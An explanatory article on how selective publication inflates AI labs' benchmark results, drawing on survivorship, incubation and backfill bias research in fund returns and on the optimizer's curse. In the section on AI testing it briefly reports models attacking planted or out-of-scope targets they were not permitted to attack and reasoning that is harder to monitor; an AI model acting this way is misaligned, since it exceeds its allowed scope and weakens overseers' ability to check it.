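# Survivorship, incubation and backfill biases in the results AI labs publish

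## What AI labs measure and what they publish

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test them throughout development and publish some of the results when they release a model. Customers use these results to choose products, and regulators and safety researchers use them to judge how dangerous a model might be. But the companies run far more tests than they publish, on more versions of a model than they release, and they often know the scores before they decide what to include in the announcement.

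People who study investment funds met the same problem when only surviving or successful funds reported their returns. They described survivorship bias (averaging only the cases that remain after the failures drop out), incubation bias (trying several candidates in private and publishing only the records of those that did well) and backfill bias (adding past results to a public record once they are known to be good). Each probably has a counterpart in AI testing.

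OpenAI, for example, published two documents when it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. One was the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Labs publish a system card with a model to report its capability and safety tests. The other was the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which ends with a release table comparing Astra's scores with those of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and of competing models from Anthropic and Google.

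### Scores and kinds of test

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, define a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. The dataset is a collection of questions or tasks, and the metric turns the model's answers into a number, often the percentage it got right. That number is the benchmark score. One execution of a test with fixed settings is a run. (Engineers also speak of a training run, one execution of the process that produces a model.)

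Two runs of the same test on the same model usually give slightly different scores, because the model picks its words partly at random. The questions are also only a sample of those the test's makers could have written. The variation from both sources is called sampling error. If a test has n independent questions and the model's true success rate is p, the standard error of the score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions, and Astra answered 38 correctly, a score of 63.33%. The formula gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 76%.

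Labs sometimes report this uncertainty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) marks a drop from 0.867 to 0.703 on handling requests for gore as statistically significant, but not a drop from 0.904 to 0.827 on hateful content. The Astra release table has no error bars.

Scores also change from day to day. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about a hundred everyday tasks on leading models once a day in the second half of August 2026. The scores changed enough that the top three models repeatedly swapped places. Some of that may come from companies modifying a model after release, which is a real change in the product rather than sampling variation.

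Labs run tests for different purposes, and the purpose determines what counts as a good result. A capability test measures how well a model does a task that people want done. One example is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which Astra scored 97.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%.

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else do it. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments and compared its score with a threshold of 31%, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile achieves. Astra scored 55.78%. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will score badly on these tests even if it knows the answers, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success. On the 60-question biology test, this raises Astra's score for the same answers from 63.33% to 90.00%,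 moving it from below the 80% threshold to above it.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, ExploitGym, and planted an easier target next to each one, in equipment the model was not supposed to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that zero attacks on this test would not establish good behavior elsewhere. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, is not settled. The release table gives 48.2%, and an appendix that OpenAI added to the card after updating the test gives 59.6% for attempted attacks.

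A lab advertising its model wants high scores on capability tests and low scores on tests of harmful propensities. A low score on a dangerous-capability test may also let the lab avoid stricter safeguards. Selection can therefore make a model look more capable or less harmful than it is, depending on the test.

### The choices between training and release

Engineers at a lab monitor its training runs, abandoning some and continuing others. During a run they save the model's state at intervals, and each saved state is called a checkpoint, or snapshot. They may build several variants from a promising checkpoint. These variants are candidates for release that differ in, for example, the last stage of training. Outsiders can see almost none of this. The card's section on Astra's training describes how data was filtered and how OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial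 and reward, but does not state how many training runs OpenAI started or how many candidates it rejected.

Somebody then decides which checkpoints to test and which tests to run. In the card, "Astra" refers to several checkpoints and configurations. OpenAI mentions interim checkpoints in its discussion of a protein-binding test. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days with a "near-final, representative version". SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received a pre-release checkpoint, a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals on biology, and two configurations with safeguards. Testing by outside groups like these is called third-party evaluation, and testing by the developer is called first-party evaluation. Outside testers are independent of the developer's hopes for the model, but they rely on the developer for checkpoints and time to test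 them.

A lab that tests several versions of a model has to choose which score to publish. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. OpenAI put the higher score in its table and said that it had done so. This is the cautious choice for a dangerous-capability test, because it reduces the risk of underestimating the model, but on an ordinary capability test the same practice would make the product look better than it is.

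A result listed under one product name may come from a different version of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. When OpenAI compared Astra with Anthropic's models on ExploitGym, it put results from Mythos in the column headed Fable and explained this in a footnote.

Elicitation is the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to draw out what a model can do. A modern model can spend more or less computation on reasoning before it answers, and a note under the Astra release table reads "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". The maximum score may not come from the highest effort setting. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which the model had done best on one test, Vending-Bench, from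 "max effort" to "high effort". If the best setting differs from test to test, a model may not be able to achieve all the maximum scores in a column at any single setting.

Other settings matter at least as much. On SRE-Bench, which tests software reverse engineering, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks with one attempt and 99.2% with four. On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. For a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean, mergeable code, similar to one in its coding product. OpenAI noted that it had not optimized the wording for the test. These decisions are reasonable and openly described, but a lab could have made them differently, and nobody outside knows how many alternatives it tried.

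Labs may also test a model at different settings from the ones users get. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 Instant as highly capable in cybersecurity based on tests at extra-high reasoning effort, although it deploys the model at low effort. This makes sense for a safety decision, where the aim is to find out what someone might get the model to do. Even then, OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training could reveal greater capability.

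Labs also choose which benchmarks to include in a release table. The table for OpenAI's Astra has 40 rows. Eight are labeled "internal", so outsiders cannot easily repeat those tests. Thirteen have no score for any competitor, which OpenAI partly explains for three of them by saying that Anthropic's Fable models refuse most of the questions. Astra wins or ties in 22 of the remaining rows and trails a competitor in five. One of the five is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, where Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. OpenAI therefore included at least some comparisons it lost. But it did not publish a list of any benchmarks it ran but left out, so it is hard to judge how much the 22 wins or ties mean.

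Finally, a lab decides which findings to include in the system card. Astra's includes some unflattering ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model in simulated hacking challenges and found that it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not specify whether internet access was allowed. More explicit instructions reduced this to 2 in 500. OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

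The public account of safeguards summarizes a fuller internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI has also retired tests that had become too easy, including two it had used to assess cybersecurity risk. It published results for two biology tests one last time before retiring them, and explained their faults. Retiring a test that has become too easy is sensible, but it also ends a series of results that readers could have compared across models.

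### Selection and the other causes of misleading scores

Selection is one of several reasons why a published score can mislead, and the remedies differ, so it helps to keep them apart.

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close variants, leak into the training data, so that the model partly reproduces answers from memory instead of working them out. OpenAI suspects this happened with ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser vulnerabilities into working attacks, on which Astra scored 100%. In one task, the model failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled from memory. The remedy for contamination is to use new questions. OpenAI assembled a similar test from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra scored 39.0%. The 61-point difference should not all be attributed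 to memory, because the original benchmark gives credit for partial progress, while the newer one requires complete attacks, some of which may be impossible.

A benchmark can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. Desai and colleagues compared the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests meant to measure the same thing ranked the models in the same order. For safety tests, the agreement was often weak. Accuracy on BBQ, which is meant to measure social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial releases. A weak correlation does not prove that a test is invalid, because two valid tests may define bias differently. But if BBQ accuracy mostly measures reasoning, publishing every BBQ result would still not show how biased the models are.

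False reporting means publishing a number that no test produced, or lying about how a test was done. It does not include honest mistakes. For example, on September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's results on the HealthBench medical tests because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The card now lists 64.7 for the professional version, while the release table lists 63.4. If the lower figure is the uncorrected one, the error made the model look slightly worse.

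Selection can inflate published results even when every number is correct. In an invented example, a model would answer 70% of a certain kind of question correctly in the long run, and a lab tests it with five prompts that make no real difference. By chance, the scores are 66, 69, 70, 72 and 75. The lab publishes the 75 and describes the prompt accurately, so an auditor who checked the files would find nothing wrong. On new questions that played no part in the choice, the model would probably score near 70. The inflation is the expected gap between the published score and the score on new questions. Its size depends on how many results the lab had to choose from and how noisy they were.

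These biases can arise without any intent to deceive. A lab may report results at the best-scoring effort level because customers can select it, drop an old benchmark because every model now passes it, or repair faulty grading software after investigating a disappointing score. If it inspects graders mainly when scores disappoint, it will correct the errors that lowered the model's score and miss those that raised it. OpenAI improved the grader for SEC-Bench Pro, a security benchmark, after finding that the public version could not reliably identify the cause of a crash. It also questioned its own perfect score on ExploitBench. Readers cannot tell from a system card whether OpenAI or any other lab usually checks favorable results as well.

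Cummins-Mburu and colleagues object that developers who publish their own model cards, as these documents are also called, can show a model's strengths and leave out its failures. They cite a 2023 case in which Google reported that a Gemini model scored 71.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while outside researchers obtained 65.22%. This large gap could come from differences in prompts or software as easily as from selective reporting. Readers can't tell which from the two published scores, because they would need to see the runs that neither side published.

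To know what the published record for Astra would look like with every result in it, a reader would need at least the number of training runs and variants that OpenAI gave up on, the checkpoints and settings it tried on each benchmark, and the scores on the benchmarks it left out of the table.

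## Survivorship, incubation and backfill in fund returns

Researchers have recovered some of the fund returns that investors never saw. Mutual funds, which sell shares to the general public, must file their returns with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the filings preserve the records of funds that later closed. Hedge funds, which take money from institutions and wealthy people, don't have to file returns, but many report to commercial databases, mostly to advertise. Since 1994 the main databases have kept the records of hedge funds that closed, and some also note each fund's listing date, the day it joined the database. Researchers can use these records to estimate how far the public averages were off.

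### A family of ten funds

To see how incubation bias works, suppose an investment company starts ten funds with its own money. In this invented example, all ten managers are equally good, and each fund has an expected return of 8% a year. In the first year, by luck, the funds return −4, 0, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 16 and 20%, which averages 8%. The company opens the best four to the public and closes the other six. Those four averaged 15%, so a buyer who trusts their record will expect 7 percentage points more than the funds are likely to earn.

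In the second year the four funds return 2, 6, 10 and 14%, again averaging 8%. The company then closes the worst one. Anyone who looks up only the funds still open will find an average second-year return of 10%. The extra 2 percentage points are survivorship bias, which would exist even if the company had never run a fund in private.

Backfill bias depends on when results enter the record. If a database starts each fund's history on the day the fund opens, it leaves out the lucky first year, although the company can still put that year in a brochure. If the database includes the first year, the average for the four funds over two years becomes 11.5%, which is 3.5 points too high. Backfill does not require incubation. The company could have opened all ten funds to investors at the start, kept them all going, and waited a year before listing the best four along with their histories. The database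 would still show 15% for the first year.

Delisting bias comes from missing returns at the end of a fund's life. For example, one of the three remaining funds might gain 4% by September of the third year, lose 30% in the autumn and close without reporting the last three months. Even a database that keeps closed funds would record a 4% gain, although investors lost about 27%.

Finally, hedge fund managers choose whether to report their returns, and this self-selection can bias the average up or down. Jagannathan, Malakhov and Novikov (2006), in *Do Hot Hands Persist Among Hedge Fund Managers?*, point out that failing funds stop reporting because they liquidate, while the most successful stop because they no longer accept new money or need to advertise.

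### Averages that leave out closed funds

*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997) measured survivorship bias using monthly returns for all known diversified equity mutual funds from 1962 to 1995, including those that had closed. Leaving out the closed funds raised the average annual return by 0.17 percentage points in one-year samples, 0.43 points in five-year samples and about 1 point in samples longer than fifteen years.

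Carhart shows that whether the yearly bias grows with the length of the sample depends on how companies decide which funds to close. Most of the closed funds in his data had done badly for several years. If companies instead closed a fund after any single bad year, every year in the sample would be biased upward by the same amount, and the length would make no difference. If companies judge funds on two-year totals, the middle year of a fund that has lasted three years counted towards two decisions, once with the first year and once with the third. A bad middle year would have put the fund at risk twice, so the survivors' middle years tend to be especially good. Longer samples contain more of these middle years, which increases the yearly bias.

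Survivorship bias is larger among hedge funds. Liang (2000), in *Hedge Funds: The Living and the Dead*, estimated it at over 2% a year and found that earlier studies disagreed partly because their databases included different numbers of closed funds. Malkiel and Saha (2004), in *Hedge Funds*, got a higher figure from TASS, one of the most widely used databases. Of the 604 funds reporting to TASS in 1996, only 124 still were in 2004.

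Their results also show how easily survivorship bias can be confused with the difference in returns between surviving funds and the rest. From 1996 to 2003, the surviving funds earned an average of 13.45% a year and the others 6.05%, a difference of 7.40 points. The average for all funds was 9.70%, so ignoring the closed funds overstates it by 3.75 points, which is the survivorship bias. For mutual funds over the same years, the difference was 4.53 points and the bias was 1.23. The bias also depends on the proportion of funds that closed, so even a large difference has little effect on the average if few did.

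A database that lists closed funds can still have survivor bias if their returns are missing. Elton, Gruber and Blake (2001), in *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database*, examined a database sold as free of survivor bias. It listed every mutual fund but had no return data for many of them. Those funds differed from the rest, so the missing data had the same effect as removing the funds.

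A fund's final losses are harder to measure, because often nobody recorded them in a database. Malkiel and Saha cite Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that lost 92% of its capital between October 1997 and October 1998 and reported none of those losses to the databases. Researchers have therefore had to guess. ThinkAdvisor (2003) described the work of two researchers who studied hedge fund returns from 1996 to 2002 with backfilled results removed. The average return would have been 0.11% a year if every fund that stopped reporting had then lost another 50%, and −6.2% if every one had lost everything.

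Malkiel and Saha declined to make such adjustments, since some funds stop reporting because they are doing well, but they accepted that their averages were probably still too high. Later estimates are less extreme. Kaiser and Haberfelner, in a study summarized by LeCompte, used hypothetical funds to estimate the effect of unreported final losses from 2002 to 2010. Their estimate averaged 2.3% a year and peaked at 11% during crisis periods. A study covered in Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Returns Dragged Down by 'Hidden Bias'* found that funds in their last twelve months underperformed others by about 6% a year. This is again a difference between groups, and the bias in the average would be much smaller because only a minority of funds are in their last year at any one time.

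The missing results described so far all made funds look better, but Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, argues that putting closed funds back can make their managers look worse than they are. Researchers measure a manager's skill by alpha, the part of a fund's return that its exposure to the market does not explain. A fund may close because its manager is bad or because an ordinary manager was unlucky. Either way, its record stops at a low point, before luck has had time to even out, and good luck does not remove funds in the same way.

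In a made-up example, a thousand managers have no skill, and each year each fund is equally likely to beat the market by 10% or trail it by 10%. Funds that trail the market in the first year close, and the others run for one more year and then stop. Half the funds end up with an average of −10%, a quarter with +10% and a quarter with 0%, so the mean of the funds' averages is −2.5%, although the true figure for every manager is zero. The average across funds in each calendar year is still zero. The error appears only when a researcher averages each fund's returns first and then averages the results, which gives a fund that lasted one year as much weight as one that lasted two.

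Linnainmaa estimated the size of this effect for 2,599 US mutual funds, using a model in which investors gradually revise their opinion of a manager. The average alpha calculated from the data was −0.71% a year, while the model's estimate of the managers' true average was 0.05%. The size of the correction, about three quarters of a percentage point, depends on the model's assumptions, such as that a manager's skill never changes. But the argument holds as long as funds tend to close after bad results. The correction applies to estimates of managers' skill and not to investors' returns, since people who held the unlucky funds did lose the money.

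### Funds tested in private

Richard Evans first heard of incubation as a doctoral student, according to an article from the Darden School of Business, where he now teaches. He had called an investment company to ask why some of its funds had excellent returns but were not open to investors. The company told him the funds were incubating.

The practice is hard to study because the failures close before most people know they exist. Evans used SEC filings to find them. In a companion paper, *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009), he looked for both of two signs that a public fund had started in private. The first was that commercial databases received the fund's first data some time after it began, so its early returns must have been added later. The second was that the company running the fund owned more than a quarter of it in the meantime. To find the private funds that never opened to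 the public, he then searched the same companies' filings for funds that had closed while the company was still a principal shareholder.

His main study, *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010), covered 1996 to 2005 and found that companies had incubated about 23% of new funds. During incubation, these funds beat ordinary funds by 3.5% a year after adjustment for risk. The lead was 9.8% without that adjustment and as little as 1.4% with other adjustments. When the companies opened the funds to the public, investors put more money into them than into other new funds, but the lead then disappeared.

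Luck is the obvious explanation, though it may not be the only one. "You take 10 funds, one is going to hit," Evans told the Darden School of Business. In his companion paper, the funds that companies opened had earned over 13 percentage points a year more than the ones they closed, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for risk. Companies seem to have chosen on raw returns, which favors funds that took big risks in a rising market. If so, picking winners may not explain all of the incubated funds' 3.5% risk-adjusted lead over ordinary funds, although the comparison may also have been too noisy to detect a difference. Private funds also have some real advantages. Their managers do not have to deal with investors moving money in and out, and *Star Creation*, a critique of incubation, notes that some companies subsidize their incubated funds until they start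 selling them. Advantages like these would also disappear at launch. The next section returns to the difference between real and chance advantages.

Companies also open incubated funds that have performed poorly. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, examined 3,610 US equity funds from 1999 to 2014 and found a similar share of incubated ones, 22.6%. Of these, 43% had done worse than comparable funds while they were private. Companies were more likely to open a weak fund if investors were putting a lot of money into funds of that type. The 3.5% is therefore an average over good and bad records, and an individual incubated record may not be inflated at all.

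The SEC lets a company advertise a fund's returns from the incubation period without mentioning the funds it closed. To remove the bias, researchers must work out which returns came from that period. Some leave out small funds, assuming that private funds have little seed money. Linnainmaa, for instance, admitted a fund to his sample once it passed $5 million. Evans found that filtering by age or by the date the fund got its ticker symbol removes the bias, but filtering by size does not.

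A fund gets its ticker, the short code under which it appears in price listings, when it becomes public, so dropping all returns before that date removes exactly the period in which the company could still have abandoned the fund quietly. An age filter drops the first months or years of every fund, which also removes the private period if the cutoff is long enough. Size is not a reliable sign of a fund's age or of whether it is public, because a company can put a lot of money into a fund that nobody outside can buy. Hedge funds show how misleading size can be, since their average size was around $100 million or more in the two years before they joined a database.

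### Returns added after the fact

That last figure comes from *The Fix is In* (Jorion and Schwarz, 2017), the most thorough study of backfill in hedge fund databases. Malkiel and Saha had earlier used the listing dates in the TASS database to separate backfilled returns from those that funds reported as they happened. In the 2004 draft of their paper, backfilled returns averaged 14.29% a year and the others 8.45%, a difference of 5.84 points. The published version (2005) put the difference at 7.3 points. Jorion and Schwarz also cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues, which estimated returns from the stock holdings that large investors must disclose to the SEC instead of from what funds told the databases. It found that performance fell by about 7.2% a year around the listing date.

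As with survivorship, the difference is larger than the error in the average. The two are related by a formula:

bias = (average backfilled return − average later return) × (backfilled months ÷ all months)

If a quarter of the months in a record are backfilled, the overall average is a quarter of the backfilled average plus three quarters of the later average. It therefore differs from the later average, which is the figure one wants, by a quarter of the gap between the two. In the invented family, the four funds that opened had averaged 15% in private and 8% afterwards, and 12 of their 24 months were backfilled, so the bias is 7 × 12/24, or 3.5 points, as before. If all four had stayed open and kept earning 8%, the same lucky first year would make up only 12 of the 120 months in a ten-year record, and the bias would shrink to 0.7 points.

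Malkiel and Saha found the same pattern. For closed and surviving funds together, they calculated a return of 12.21% a year with backfilled results and 9.29% without them. The backfill bias was therefore about 2.9 percentage points, roughly half the difference between backfilled and later returns.

For years, the usual remedy for backfill was to cut the first 12 or 24 months from every fund's record. Jorion and Schwarz tested it on two databases, TASS and HFR, which together held more than 34,000 funds before they narrowed the sample. The median fund had 16 months of backfilled returns, which a 24-month cut would remove, but about 10% of the funds had more than six years and 5% had more than ten. A fund with ten years of backfill contributes as many backfilled months as ten funds with one year each, and a 24-month cut leaves eight of those ten years in place. The cut also discards valid returns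 from funds that listed early.

Before any cut, 40% of the monthly returns in the combined databases were backfilled. Cutting 12 months from each fund reduced this to 33%, and cutting 24 months reduced it to 29%. The effect on the average return was similarly modest:

| Returns included | Average return, 1994–2015 |
|---|---|
| All | 10.26% |
| Without each fund's first 12 months | 9.24% |
| Without each fund's first 24 months | 8.82% |
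| Without each fund's first 36 months | 8.59% |
| Only after the listing date | 5.89% |

The total bias is about 4.4 percentage points, and dropping each fund's first 24 months of returns removes only a third of it. The 4.4 figure is probably a little high, because Jorion and Schwarz weighted every calendar year equally. Funds had backfilled 99% of the 1994 returns, so the corrected figure for that year, a loss of 16.36%, comes from very few funds. Without 1994, their yearly figures give a bias of about 3.6 points, and dropping the early months would still miss most of it.

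Jorion and Schwarz found that managers took more risk after listing than before, which counts against the idea that the drop came from greater caution rather than selection. Funds moved more closely with the rest of their category after listing, and their average alpha fell from 0.79% a month to −0.11%.

Backfill also distorted what researchers believed about which funds do well. In TASS, the smallest quarter of funds appeared to beat the largest quarter by 0.77% per quarter, and cutting the first 24 months of each fund's returns only halved the gap. Removing all returns from before each fund's listing date reversed the gap and left it statistically insignificant. Funds are usually small and young in the months they backfill, so the lucky months made being small or young look like an advantage. Some findings survived the correction. Funds with the best recent returns still beat those with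 the worst by almost as much over the following three months.

Jorion and Schwarz recommend dropping every return from before a fund's listing date, however long that period was. This discards some valid returns, because a fund may have had outside investors long before it joined a database. They think removing the bias completely is worth that small loss.

Many databases do not give listing dates, and TASS stopped recording them after March 2011. A researcher's software may treat a blank date as meaning that nothing was backfilled. Jorion and Schwarz restored almost 6,000 dates by comparing monthly copies of TASS to see when each fund first appeared, and the average return fell from 7.03% to 5.66%.

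Few researchers have such copies, so Jorion and Schwarz also found a way to estimate the dates from the database itself. Databases usually give new funds consecutive identification numbers, so funds with neighboring numbers probably joined at about the same time. A fund must also have been operating when it joined. In one of their examples, five funds with neighboring numbers all had returns between July 2008 and January 2011, so they must have joined in that window. In a group of five, the fund with the least backfill has about five months of it on average, and adding five months to July 2008 gives an estimate of December 2008. The actual dates were near the end of November.

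The full method uses groups of 20 funds and takes as its estimate the third month after the start of the period in which most of them have returns. The estimate is within three months of the true date for 52% of funds and within a year for about 82%. A fixed cut of 12 or 24 months is within three months of the true date for only about 10%. In HFR, dropping returns from before the estimated dates left a sample that was still 6% backfilled and kept 91% of the returns reported on time. The 24-month cut left a sample that was 30% backfilled and kept 83% of the returns reported on time.

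A fund's listing date can be misleading even when it is correct. Aggarwal and Jorion (2010), in *Hidden Survivorship in Hedge Fund Returns*, found that 60% of the funds that joined TASS between April 1999 and November 2001 had probably come from a merger with another database. The merger brought over only funds that were still operating, so their earlier returns had a survivorship bias that averaged more than 5% a year, although they looked like ordinary backfill.

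The measured share of backfilled returns also depends on when the database is examined. When Jorion and Schwarz looked at TASS as it stood in 2006, only 6% of the returns for 2005 were backfilled. Ten years later, the figure for 2005 in the combined databases was 41%, because more funds had joined in the meantime and added their past returns. The most recent years in a database of this kind always appear to have the least backfill, because funds that join later have not yet added their returns for those years.

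### Matching funds to AI models

No study seems to apply these corrections systematically to AI results, so the matches below are analogies, some closer than others.

| In fund research | Closest counterpart in AI testing | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| A fund | A model variant tested with fixed settings | A lab can change a prompt or effort level in minutes and get a new candidate |
| A monthly return | The score from one run of a benchmark | Benchmarks use different tasks and scales |
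| A closed fund missing from the average | An abandoned training run or variant, or a test result the lab left out | No regulator's filing preserves the missing results for outsiders |
| An incubated fund | A variant that a lab tests in private before choosing what to release | Variants often come from the same checkpoint and may differ very little |
| A backfilled return | A score the lab already knew when it decided to publish that benchmark or setting | The published score may carry no date |
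| The listing date | The day a lab commits itself to a model version, a benchmark and settings | The lab may never do this publicly |
| Missing final returns | Scores on a benchmark after the lab stops reporting it | The lab may have stopped because the test became too easy |
| The choice to report to a database | The choice to submit a model to an outside test | A fund can send its whole history to a database, while an outside test may cover one skill |

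Selection bias is easier to correct in AI results than in fund returns in one respect, because a model can be retested. Researchers can't rerun a fund's good year to see whether it was luck, so they have to wait for later returns or discard the suspicious ones. If a lab published the best of several scores, a new test of the same version with the same settings would give an estimate free of that selection, without anyone needing to know how many scores the lab chose from. This works only while the version is available, and the test needs new questions if the old ones may have leaked into the training data. Outsiders also cannot retest a variant that the lab never released.

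The analogy is too optimistic in another respect, because the backfill formula needs a series of comparable monthly results from before and after the listing date. A release table has one score per benchmark, and the scales mean different things. Averaging a mathematics score with a rate of attacks on forbidden targets makes no sense, and there is often no second score on the same test to compare with the first. A mutual fund also produces a new return every month, whether or not its managers want it to, whereas a model gets a new score only if somebody runs the test. Cutting off the early part of the record works well for funds with known listing dates, but it could leave no results for a newly released model. The section on adjusting published scores from outside the lab covers alternatives.

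## How picking the best of several results inflates a score

The five prompts in the earlier example made no real difference to the model's answers. But candidates usually differ somewhat, so part of the winner's lead may be real.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest one is probably too high. As *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out, the mistake is in the estimate of the chosen option's value, not in the decision to choose it.

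### The winner's lead

Suppose a lab tests N variants once each. The score of each variant has three parts:

observed score = average + true difference + noise

The average is the mean true score of the variants this lab builds, and the true difference is how far one variant's true score lies above or below that average. The true differences have a standard deviation of τ (tau), and the noise has a standard deviation of σ (sigma). We assume for now that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that they are independent of each other and from one variant to the next. The variances of independent quantities add, so the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²).

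The highest of N scores lies some number of standard deviations above the average. That number, m(N), is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an integral for it, which for the maximum is

m(N) = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the proportion of draws below x. A computer can evaluate this easily. The result is 0.56 for two candidates, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.04 for thirty. The expected lead of the best variant over the average is therefore

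lead = m(N) × √(τ² + σ²)

Some of this lead is real. If τ and σ are equal, a variant that scores 4 points above the average owes, on average, 2 points to ability and 2 to luck. If the noise has four times the variance of the true differences, ability accounts for only a fifth of the 4 points. In general, the real share is τ²/(τ² + σ²). The same share applies to the winner, because the lab picked it on its observed score alone, and knowing that it won adds nothing to what the score already shows. The rest is inflation:

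real lead = m(N) × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

inflation = m(N) × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

Testing more variants makes the lead bigger but does not change the share of it that is real.

Evans's incubated mutual funds lost their lead after launch. That would be expected if τ were close to zero, but it would also have happened if the funds had real advantages that ended at launch. A saved model stays the same unless the lab changes it, so retesting it can show whether its lead was real or due to luck.

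### Ten variants and 500 questions

Suppose a lab tests ten variants on 500 questions, and each gets about 70% right. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 percentage points. Suppose also that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2.05²), or 2.28 points, and the winner should score 1.54 × 2.28, or about 3.5 points, above the average.

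The real share is 1/(1 + 4.2), or 19%, so on a fresh test the lead would shrink from 3.5 points to about 0.7. The lab would publish a score of about 73.5% for a model whose true score is about 70.7%. The winner is probably a little better than a variant picked at random, so picking it was worth doing, but the published score makes the gain look five times as large as it is.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are in percentage points and are illustrations calculated from the formulas above, not measurements.

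| Change to the example | Winner's lead | Real part | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 variants instead of 10 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 30 variants instead of 10 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 questions instead of 500 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| True differences three times as wide (τ = 3) | 5.6 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Identical variants (τ = 0) | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

The first few extra variants cause most of the inflation. Going from ten variants to thirty increases it by only a third. Using four times as many questions halves σ and reduces the inflation by more than half, because a less noisy test also picks better variants.

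Larger true differences between variants reduce the inflation because noise then has less effect on which variant wins. In a correction to the original article's simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. If one variant is truly 10 points better than the other nine, it will nearly always win, and its score will be almost free of inflation. The formulas assume that no variant stands out like this.

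The last row of the table picks a winner among ten copies of the same thing, and researchers have run almost exactly that experiment. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested AI coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, running each configuration ten times without changes. With τ at zero, the best of the ten runs should beat their average by about 1.54 standard deviations.

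In the four configurations described most fully, the standard deviations were 1.0, 1.4, 1.0 and 1.8 points, so the predicted lead averages 2.0 points. The actual leads were 1.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 2.9 points, an average of 1.85. The formula is close on average, though it can be a point off in any one case. Scores varied even in the two configurations that used temperature 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word.

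The σ of 2.05 in the example may be too low for real tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Messing, 2026) found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the example's σ is 40% too small, the true σ would be about 3.4 points. If all the extra error affected each variant separately, the inflation in the example would rise from 2.8 to about 5 points.

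### Variants that answer the same questions

One of the four configurations solved an average of 31.4% of the tasks over ten runs. The standard error formula gives 2.1 points for that score, but the standard deviation across the runs was only 1.0 point. The formula gives a larger figure because it allows for chance in which tasks the test contains, and all ten runs used the same tasks.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation in a model's answers prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. Their variances add up to the total variance, so in this configuration, where prediction noise is 1.0 points and total noise is 2.1 points, data noise is about 1.8 points.

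When a lab tests all its variants on the same questions, their scores share part of the data noise. If the questions happen to be easy, every variant scores higher and the ranking stays the same, so picking the winner does not inflate the score through this shared noise. The shared noise can still make all the scores too high or too low, but the two are equally likely if the lab did not choose the questions for their results.

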